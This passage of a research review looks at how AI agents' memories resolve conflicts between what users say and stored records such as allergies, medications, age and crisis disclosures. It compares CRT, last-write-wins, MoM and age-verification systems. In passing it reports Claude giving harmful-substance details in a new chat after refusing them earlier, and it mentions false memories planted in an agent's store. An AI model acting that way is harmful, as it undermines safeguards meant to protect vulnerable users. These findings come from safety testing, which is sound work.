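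The model also tended to accept the record without questioning it. It sometimes missed contradictions between a patient's reported symptoms and the examination notes, accepted impossible changes in height and weight, or gave recommendations without flagging that the allergy history was missing. With full clinical notes, about 6% of answers confused the order of events, for example by treating a discontinued medicine as current. Asking a second model to criticise each answer removed nearly all of these errors, although the researchers used the same automated rater to find the errors and to check whether they were gone. This supports a separate checking step, but not necessarily one that works from extracted memories.

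The artificial records place another limit on what Pugh and colleagues can claim. Gemini wrote the discrepancies, the conversations that contain them and the severity labels. Real patients may be vaguer than a model told to include a particular conflict, and no clinician judged whether the 83 scenarios labelled safety-critical deserved that label. The researchers acknowledge both problems and call for a test with real conversations, the same patients' records and labels from clinicians.

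The engine's severity grades look weak even by the study's own labels, which they matched 28% of the time. Grading every discrepancy "low" would have matched 49%, because 119 of the 243 scenarios have that label. Pugh and colleagues also report that the engine's grade was within one level of the label in 81.5% of scenarios, but grading every discrepancy "medium" would have been within one level in all of them.

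The study reports no comparable measurement for urgency. Safety recall is the share of safety-critical scenarios in which the engine flagged any discrepancy. The published prompt specifies severity and a confidence score but not σ, and the sample output doesn't include σ either. So the study shows that the system notices many dangerous discrepancies, but it doesn't show whether the system can tell which ones are dangerous.

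Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 reduced detection of discrepancies from 84% to 73% with ideal memories and from 71% to 56% in the full pipeline, where GPT-5.4 missed a third of the safety-critical scenarios. The newer model's memories were more faithful to the conversation and contained fewer duplicates. Pugh and colleagues describe it as more conservative because it more often decided that a memory agreed with the record or had no clinical relevance. They prefer GPT-4o because a missed discrepancy is riskier than a false alarm. They may be right, but they didn't measure how many false alarms either model raised on the synthetic sessions, so we can't weigh those against GPT-4o's extra detections. Developers should rerun the tests before upgrading the model in such a system.

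### Reception and a related design

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of long-running AI agents, calls Pugh and colleagues' separation of the two stores the "strongest governance pattern" in its section on health care, and credits it with never letting a less authoritative statement silently replace a more authoritative one. That is true of the clinical stream, but not of a fact that exists only in the narrative stream, such as an allergy the patient has reported but no clinician has recorded. The survey also treats the record as the authoritative source, a stronger view than that of Pugh and colleagues, who regard it as a historical baseline that needs checking against the patient's experience.

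PIA, a health agent that turns conversations into structured records, accepts a test result only if the test's name exactly matches one in a curated dictionary, and it queues unfamiliar names for review (*PIA*, 2026). This keeps garbled entries out, but a matching name doesn't show that the patient remembered the value correctly. The paper reports no numerical comparison with other memory frameworks.

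The PIA team also noticed that users choose when to report. In a pilot, eight of the nine nights of sleep that users mentioned were bad. Even if every report were accurate, an agent that averaged them would conclude that the user sleeps badly. Comparing each statement with a clinical record wouldn't reveal this bias, because no single statement would be wrong.

### Asking the patient directly

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* (Deo, Goto and colleagues, 2025) describes AMREC, a voice agent that questions the patient directly, whereas Pugh and colleagues' system only listens in the background. A small language model first converts each prescription on the patient's list into 18 standard items. The agent then goes through the list with the patient, one medicine at a time, and corrects any differences. Finally, it asks about medicines that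 aren't on the list and collects the missing details.

The model that reads the prescriptions was 98.3% accurate. This figure can't be compared with Pugh and colleagues' 84.4%, because reading a written prescription is much easier than noticing a conflict in a chat about exercise. In user testing, the agent could confirm, correct, remove and add medicines. Deo and colleagues do not report in their summary of the work how often the final list was right.

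AMREC would reach lisinopril on its list and ask whether the patient still takes it, so it wouldn't depend on the patient mentioning the drug or on an extraction step keeping it. But somebody has to schedule the interview, and the list can go out of date again between interviews. Pugh and colleagues consider such structured questioning a poor fit for casual conversation.

The two approaches could work together. When a background check detects that a patient has mentioned stopping a drug, the agent could ask two or three precise questions about that drug alone. For the peanut bar, one question would have been enough: "Your record lists a peanut allergy. Has a doctor told you that you no longer have it?" Pugh and colleagues mention this sort of clarification as a possible use of their system but tested only the detection.

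Few researchers have gone beyond detection. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 studies published up to June 2024. The tools in all of them helped to compile a medication history, mostly by extracting drug names and doses from clinical notes. Two also identified discrepancies between lists, but none helped to resolve them. Only one study tested a tool's usability. The search predates AMREC and Pugh and colleagues' system, and the review excluded studies focused on allergies or on whether patients take their medicines.

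Tabja Bortesi and colleagues also note that the benefits of reconciliation by people remain uncertain. One systematic review linked pharmacist-led reconciliation in hospitals to fewer readmissions and emergency visits, while a similar one found no significant reduction in the use of health care. A third, from the Cochrane network, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. An AI system could detect every discrepancy without making patients healthier if detection doesn't lead to useful action.

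### Who reads the alerts

The real coaching sessions give a rough idea of how many alerts a deployed system might produce. Pugh and colleagues ran the engine on memories from all 432 sessions, which had no planted discrepancies. Of the 1,124 results, 83.3% had no clinical relevance, 16.6% were gaps, and none were contradictions. The researchers reviewed the gaps and found real medical content, such as symptoms and medication changes.

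That comes to about 187 gaps, or one for every 2.3 sessions. A programme with 1,000 patients and one session each per week would produce roughly 430 a week. If a nurse spent five minutes on each, that would take 36 hours, close to a full-time job. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the engine compared what real people said with invented records. A medicine that a patient's doctor had prescribed would count as a gap if Synthea hadn't included it in the record.

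A clinic would want to see only the alerts that matter, but the engine gives it little to sort them by, because the severity grades are unreliable and the urgency flag is untested. Showing clinicians only contradictions would hide most of the discrepancies. Of the 205 planted discrepancies that the engine detected with ideal memories, it classed 176 as gaps and only 29 as contradictions.

Hospitals have long dealt with software that raises too many alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. On review, 92% of them were clinically insignificant, leaving about four useful alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to raise 75% fewer alerts.

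According to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, studies of hospital prescribing repeatedly find that clinicians override more than 90% of drug allergy warnings, and the prescribers judged most of those overrides appropriate. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who get used to dismissing false alerts can also overlook true ones.

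These warnings appear while a doctor is prescribing, whereas a coaching agent's alerts could wait in a queue, so the override rates may not apply to them. Unhelpful alerts are still a problem, particularly for penicillin. Most penicillin allergy labels are wrong, so many patients who deny the allergy will be right, and even an engine that works perfectly will flag all of them. Such an alert is useful if it leads to an allergy test, but a clinic with no capacity for testing will have little reason to act on it.

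An entry can stay uncorrected even after doctors agree that it is wrong. In a small study of older patients, *Intervention for a correct medication list and medication use in older adults*, researchers found 24 discrepancies in the medication lists of seven people in hospital. The patients' doctors accepted all 24 as errors, but only ten corrections reached the discharge summary. A later review, *Patient Engagement Interventions to Improve Medication Management of Older Patients*, attributes the shortfall mainly to lack of time.

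Clinicians have even less time outside hospital. *Framework for Improving Patient Safety*, which proposes a medication list that patients keep up to date at home, notes that reconciliation at a routine appointment depends on the clinician, who has the least time. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that the health service in England already lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews. A coaching agent that sends every gap to the same clinicians would add to that backlog.

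Patients can do some of the checking themselves. *An Observational Study to Evaluate the Usability and Intent to Adopt* describes a tablet app on which patients arriving for an appointment update their medication list and mark the medicines they want to discuss. They then go through the list with the clinician on a shared screen, so the clinician can act on any discrepancies during the appointment.

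Pugh and colleagues suggest sending urgent findings to the care team, asking the patient about moderate ones and saving minor ones for the next visit. They leave open when an agent should alert a clinician and when it should ask the patient, and the two cases suggest different answers. The agent needs to warn the patient with the peanut bar before the next bite, because a nurse might not read a message in time. The patient who has stopped lisinopril needs a prescriber, because only a prescriber can change the order or choose another drug.

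When the patient is right, someone also has to correct the record, which the agent can't do. Until then, every new remark about the drug or allergy can raise the same alert again. Some developers are considering systems that could edit the allergy field themselves, for instance by downgrading a penicillin allergy after a patient has taken amoxicillin without trouble. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* treats permission for such edits as a question of governance as much as technology. A wellness app sold directly to consumers may have no access to the record and no care team, so its alerts could go only to the user, whose memory is in doubt.

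## Requiring more than the user's word

Pugh and colleagues' system reports a conflict and leaves the decision to a person. Many agents have no nurse or doctor to refer a conflict to, so their developers need a rule for when a new statement is strong enough to replace an old fact. The user's word is enough for most facts, but for a few, such as a drug allergy or the user's age, a developer can require further evidence, like a test result or an identity document.

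### The rule to beat

Database engineers have long used last-write-wins, a rule that keeps the later of two conflicting entries. It is fast and requires no judgement about evidence, so researchers use it as a baseline for more careful rules. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory system that applies a rule of this kind only where the order of the statements defines the correct answer, and states that the rule itself "does not establish semantic truth".

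Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, ran a plain last-write-wins program on the conflict questions in MemoryAgentBench, the benchmark that includes FactConsolidation, and it answered 80% of them correctly. In 67 other questions, the expected answer depended on a statement the program had overwritten. For example, one text gave India's capital first as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, a town in Italy, but the expected answer was New Delhi. Two long-context models answered only 10% and 12% of those 67 questions correctly, so having the old statement available rarely helped them.

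### How the Conflict Resolution Tracer decides

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026) propose a stricter rule, the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They built it for teams of AI agents that share one memory, but it could also serve a single agent and its user. Ordinary code makes every decision, without a language model.

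First, the program checks where a statement came from and rates the evidence for it.

| Type of evidence | Rating |
|---|---|
| User input that the software has verified as coming from the user | 1.00 |
| Database record | 0.90 |
| Output of a tool, such as a sensor reading | 0.85 |
| Reference to a document | 0.75 |
| An AI agent's claim with nothing to support it | 0.30 |
| Unsigned evidence | 0.10 |

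The program multiplies this rating by the relevance of the evidence. It ignores any confidence figure an AI agent assigns to its own statement, because the agent could always assign a high one.

Next, the program checks whether the entry keeps switching between values. If so, it freezes the entry, so that repeating a claim isn't enough to get it accepted. This could also stop a user from fixing a mistake that they keep having to correct.

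If the new statement contradicts the stored one, the program gives each of them a score between 0 and 1:

Ψ = w_R · R + w_C · C + w_T · T.

R is recency, which starts at 1 and by default halves every 24 hours. C is the evidence rating. T is the source's track record, the share of its past statements in the same subject area that outside checks confirmed. For a new source, T starts at 0.5. By default the three weights are equal, so the score is a plain average.

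The program chooses the statement with the higher score if the gap is at least 0.05. If the gap is smaller, the program abstains, leaving the old statement in force and keeping the new one as a pending alternative. When it chooses one statement, it archives the other instead of deleting it and keeps a history of where both came from.

### A two-year-old allergy entry

Suppose a hospital database has listed a user's penicillin allergy for two years, and today the user says, "No allergies." CRT's default settings produce these scores if the evidence is fully relevant and neither source has a track record.

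| | Allergy entry | New denial |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidence | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Track record | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Score (average)** | **0.47** | **0.83** |

The denial outscores the entry by 0.37, more than seven times the required gap. Most of that difference comes from recency, because the entry's recency score has halved 730 times. The denial would beat even an entry from this morning, since a database record trails a user's denial by the required gap in less than two hours.

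The denial also gets the higher evidence rating, because the software has verified that the message came from the user. The user could still be wrong about the allergy.

Different settings change the result less than one might expect.

| Change to the settings | Allergy entry | Denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial gets the lowest evidence rating, 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Denial wins |
| Database has always been right and the user always wrong | 0.63 | 0.67 | CRT abstains |
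| Recency ignored, with evidence and track record counting half each | 0.70 | 0.75 | Denial wins |
| The same, but with a casual denial rated 0.30 as evidence | 0.70 | 0.40 | Allergy entry wins |

If both sources have the same track record, no choice of weights can make the allergy entry win, because the denial is newer and has a higher evidence rating. At best, a heavy weight on track record narrows the gap until CRT abstains, which would be a good outcome here because the allergy entry stays in effect. For the entry to win outright, the developer also has to lower the evidence rating of a casual denial.

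Those settings would be wrong for an address. Under the defaults, "lives in Leeds" correctly outscores a three-month-old "lives in Bristol" by 0.83 to 0.50. If recency didn't count, the two statements would tie and the agent would keep recommending bakeries in Bristol. A developer therefore has to choose the weights and ratings separately for each kind of fact.

Ignoring recency for allergies also causes a problem when an allergist's test comes back negative. The result is a database record, so it gets the same 0.90 rating as the old entry, and CRT abstains, leaving the disproved allergy in place. Jlassi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't distinguish good evidence from poor evidence of the same type.

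A developer could fix this with finer ratings, for example 0.50 for a childhood reaction that nobody has tested, 0.30 for a casual denial and 0.90 for a supervised test. If evidence and track record each count for half, the scores are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70. The agent would then keep the allergy entry after a casual denial but overwrite it after a supervised test.

### Fewer wrong overwrites, fewer decisions

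Jlassi and colleagues compared CRT with last-write-wins on three tests. They counted an incorrect overwrite whenever the right value was available but the system chose a wrong one.

| Test | Rule | Cases decided | Correct, of those decided | Incorrect overwrites, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent memories (3,456 cases) | Last-write-wins | 97% | 59% | 23.3% |
| | CRT | 58% | 69% | 12.7% |
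| Questions about web sources (495 cases) | Last-write-wins | 89% | 38% | 12.2% |
| | CRT | 21% | 42% | 3.9% |
| Rumours on Twitter (1,950 cases) | Last-write-wins | 100% | 16% | Not measurable |
| | CRT | 74% | 18% | Not measurable |

The drop in incorrect overwrites was too large to be due to chance on both tests that measured it. Accuracy clearly improved only on the invented memories, and CRT left so many of those cases unresolved that it gave fewer correct answers overall (40% of all cases, against 57%).

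Whether this is a good trade depends on what each kind of failure costs, as in the replacement rule described earlier. Jlassi and colleagues suggest choosing the settings that minimise

c_ow · P_ow + c_ab · P_ab,

where P_ow and P_ab are the rates of incorrect overwrites and abstentions, and c_ow and c_ab are their costs. On the invented memories, CRT made 523 fewer incorrect overwrites and left 1,342 more cases undecided. By this formula, it beats last-write-wins if an incorrect overwrite costs more than about 2.6 times as much as an undecided case. On the web questions, the break-even point is about 6.8. A wrongly cleared allergy easily costs that much more than an open question, but a wrong restaurant preference probably doesn't.

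The three-signal formula may be more elaborate than necessary. On the invented memories, a version that used only the sources' track records made incorrect overwrites in 13.3% of its decisions, nearly as low as the full version's rate, but it was less accurate, at 64%. Jlassi and colleagues reported no separate results for medical facts, so nobody has shown that these gains carry over to patients who contradict their records.

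### Settling a dispute later

Abstaining is useful only if the agent can later act on better evidence. *MoM* (2026) describes a 140-trial test of this. In each trial, two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to indicate which was newer or more reliable. After eight distracting messages, a check established which location was correct.

The MoM system stored both reports of an object's location and flagged the conflict every time someone asked before the check. After the check, it gave the right location 98% of the time. A store that kept all the messages exposed the conflict in 96% of cases before the check, but led to the right answer only 57% of the time after it. Graphiti usually chose one report as soon as the second arrived, and was right 39% of the time after the check. Last-write-wins never registered a conflict and was right only by chance.

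An agent that has marked a denied allergy as unresolved therefore has to store the allergist's letter when it arrives and record that the letter settles the dispute. Otherwise, the model may have to weigh all the old statements again each time the user asks about antibiotics. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) makes the same distinction between retaining a claim and accepting it as fact.

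### Whom to ask

Asking is often the quickest way to get better evidence, but current models are poor at it. Yang and colleagues assembled their unresolved cases into a benchmark called TANGLE, in which more than one response can be good. Besides disagreements between sources, it includes 193 cases in which a preference depends on circumstances the user hasn't mentioned and 121 in which a habit keeps changing back and forth.

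Two language models graded the responses on five skills, scoring each from 0 to 4, and their scores agreed fairly well. None of the five models tested reached an average of 15 out of 20, even when given every relevant memory. All five did worst at asking for the missing information. On a sample of 60 cases, one grader's scores averaged 3.3 for noticing the conflict and 1.5 for asking about it.

Some of the cases show why "ask the user" is too simple. In one, a mother who works as a nurse wants clear instructions for her daughter's medicine at home and at daycare. A clinic record lists ibuprofen as unsafe for the child. The mother says the paediatrician recommended it, and suspects the clinic has mixed up two patients with similar names. Pharmacy records show that she has repeatedly bought children's ibuprofen, but a daycare log reports that the girl vomited after taking it. The mother doesn't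 recognise the handwriting in the log.

The agent can't settle this by asking the mother, because she has already given her account. The purchases show that she has used the drug, but not that it is safe. The agent should not give any instructions about ibuprofen until the paediatrician has confirmed the plan and someone has checked whether the records belong to the right child.

In another case, a shop owner asks whether her bank account is a business account. Two bank employees told her that it is, but her accountant gave her a printed summary that classes it as personal. A majority vote among the sources would favour the employees. Yang and colleagues think the right next step is to get written confirmation from the bank, and the user is again the wrong person to ask.

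The researchers tried several fixed rules: take the newest value, take the majority value, always trust the same kind of source, or always ask first. None adapted to the particular conflict, and the majority rule produced a tie in 28% of the cases where they applied it. Their scoring rewards tailored responses, so fixed rules were bound to score poorly.

Their own method has the model choose one of six actions before it replies: commit to an answer, cover each possibility, ask the user, verify with an outside source, wait, or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. All three models tested got better at matching their advice to the strength of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of the cases where sources disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall and still committed to one answer in 40% of those cases.

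An agent also can't ask about a conflict that its memory has lost. When memory systems had to extract the facts from conversations, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 92% of cases and Mem0 in 69%, while A-Mem and MemOS did so in fewer than half.

### Asking only when it matters

An agent can put off many of its questions until it is about to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a shipping address that the user stated 60 days ago and nothing has contradicted since. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is sending something valuable, a check may be worthwhile. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check it from the entry alone.

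The paper adds that a check has no value if it can't change what the agent does. If a user planning a trip says "no allergies" while the agent is only booking a hotel, the agent needn't ask about penicillin then. It should ask before it says anything about antibiotics, perhaps months later, so it must store the disagreement until then. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a fact marked as unresolved can trigger a request for confirmation.

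### A stated age

Assistant companies already refuse to rely only on users' word about whether they are adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use. When OpenAI isn't confident in the estimate, it applies the protections for teenagers.

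This estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, and users can't change that date in the settings. An adult can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. It therefore gives a successful identity check more weight than a birthday the user typed.

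Anthropic treats a user's claim to be an adult differently from a claim to be a minor. In December 2025, it explained that people who sign up for Claude must affirm that they are 18 or over. If a user later mentions being younger, software flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. The later statement prompts a check instead of replacing the earlier one. This makes sense if treating a child as an adult is a worse mistake than treating an adult as a child.

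An assistant's memory can weaken such checks. In January and February 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) posed as teenagers while using Claude. When they dodged questions about their age, Claude assumed they were teenagers and answered accordingly. But Claude could store a tester's claim to be an adult in its profile of the user, and users could edit that profile themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic announced plans to ask some users for stronger evidence in the form of an identity document and a live selfie, Gizmodo reported.

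Stricter checks also affect users who have told the truth. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version of ChatGPT and had to provide more personal details to leave it. If the identity check fails, the restrictions may remain, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that users can run out of attempts.

Requiring stronger evidence can shut out someone who is unable to provide it. In *Help with age verification* (2026), posted in May on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision people, a user reports that Anthropic paused their Claude account after finding signs that a child was using it. The face check kept failing, and the age-verification link was due to expire within 28 days, after which the user expected to lose every chat and memory in the account. This is one person's report, written before Anthropic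 had answered the appeal.

Sometimes the company that applies the restriction can't correct the error either. In some US states, app stores must verify users' ages and share the result with developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that Claude's mobile app blocks anyone the store lists as under 18. An adult with the wrong age on file has to get the app store to correct it.

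### A changed address or phone number

Contact details change often, and the user normally knows them best. But a thief who gets into someone's account may start by changing them. Under US identity-theft rules, if a card issuer receives a change of address and then, within a window of at least 30 days, a request for a new or additional card, it may not send the card until it has checked the change. One permitted way to check is to notify the customer at the old address.

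That check works only because the bank has kept the old address. An agent that handles payments or deliveries has the same reason to keep a replaced phone number for a while. If a message to the old number brings the reply "I never changed this", the agent learns that the change may be fraudulent, which it could not have learned by messaging the new number. Requiring confirmation from a second source also partly protects against false memories that someone else has planted in the agent's store.

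None of the memory tests discussed so far includes a fraudulent change of contact details, so they don't measure how often an agent would accept one.

### "I'm fine" after a crisis

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they have been thinking about suicide, and in April says, "I'm fine now." Both statements may be true, but the second is weak evidence that the danger has passed. According to *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide*, people who die by suicide have often hidden their intent, and some had seemed to be getting better. Of those who had been in touch with British mental health services in the year before they died and had a risk assessment at their last contact, staff had rated 83% at low or no risk.

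These figures come from people who died, so they don't show how much danger a person who says "I'm fine" is in. The March statement is also weak evidence. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 referrals to psychiatric services in Scotland. Suicidal thoughts were present in 76% of emergency cases and 33% of the others, but were only very weakly associated with later suicide. An assistant that treated one disclosure as a permanent warning would restrict many people who are in little danger.

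OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separately from its ordinary memory, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases spanning several conversations, these updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't specify how long the notes last or whether a later "I'm fine" cancels them.

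Without such notes, a warning can disappear even if the user never takes it back. When testers from Common Sense Media showed signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude refused to give them details about harmful substances, but it provided those details in a new chat, even with its memory switched on.

One study tested a case similar to the April message. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help, then asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history. The chatbots recommended help again after the change of subject in 54% of conversations, but the rate for individual chatbots ranged from 1% to 99%. They did so much more often if the user had expressed an intention to act.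 In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner after a refusal.

Each of those conversations took place in a single session, and the user never claimed to have recovered. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated longer relationships based on chat histories donated by 22 real users. An assistant with memory held 60 sessions with each simulated user. Halfway through, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some versions, the user later seemed to recover but was still in distress.

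After the crisis, the assistant's advice fit the user's state less well than it did in matching conversations without a crisis, mainly because it recommended next steps too early. It also often left out follow-up that clinicians would expect. The assistant had a memory throughout, so storing the disclosure didn't ensure good care.

Neither study measured whether an assistant keeps an earlier disclosure in memory after the user says they are fine. Until someone does, the safest reading of the evidence is that the assistant should keep the March statement, with its date, for a limited period and take "I'm fine" as a reason to ask how things are going.

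### The right to correct and to delete

Mistakes in memory become harder to correct with every rule that restricts replacing a stored fact. For example, an agent that requires a test before it accepts a user's statement that they aren't allergic to penicillin will reject many true statements. The law gives users some protection against this, in medical records and elsewhere.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data can also require a company to stop using it for most purposes while the company checks it. A user could therefore insist that an assistant stop acting on a disputed allergy entry before anyone confirms whether the allergy is real. CRT, by contrast, keeps the old statement in force when it abstains.

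California's privacy regulations let a business refuse a correction if the disputed information is more likely than not accurate. That amounts to a 50% threshold, no matter how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the allergy still had a 49% chance of being real after the user denied it, so a business couldn't refuse the correction on that ground, even though keeping the warning was by far the safer choice.

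These rights apply when a user asks for a correction, and a passing "no allergies" isn't such a request. An agent can reasonably keep a warning despite a casual remark and still offer the user a clear way to dispute the entry, attach an objection to it, as patients can with a medical record, and have a person review it.

A user who asks to delete an entry isn't claiming that any of it is false. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many situations, including when they withdraw the consent a company relied on to store their health information. Designs that never discard anything need an exception for this right. If a user exercises it, the developer has to remove the allergy from CRT's archive or Letta's file history as well as from the active memory.

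Common Sense Media calls users' control over Claude's profile of them a real gain for privacy but also a risk, since a teenager can remove the details that made Claude more careful. When a user deletes an allergy, the agent can reduce that risk by warning the user what it will no longer know. It should then leave the field empty rather than store "User has no allergies", because an agent with no information about allergies has a reason to ask before it discusses antibiotics.
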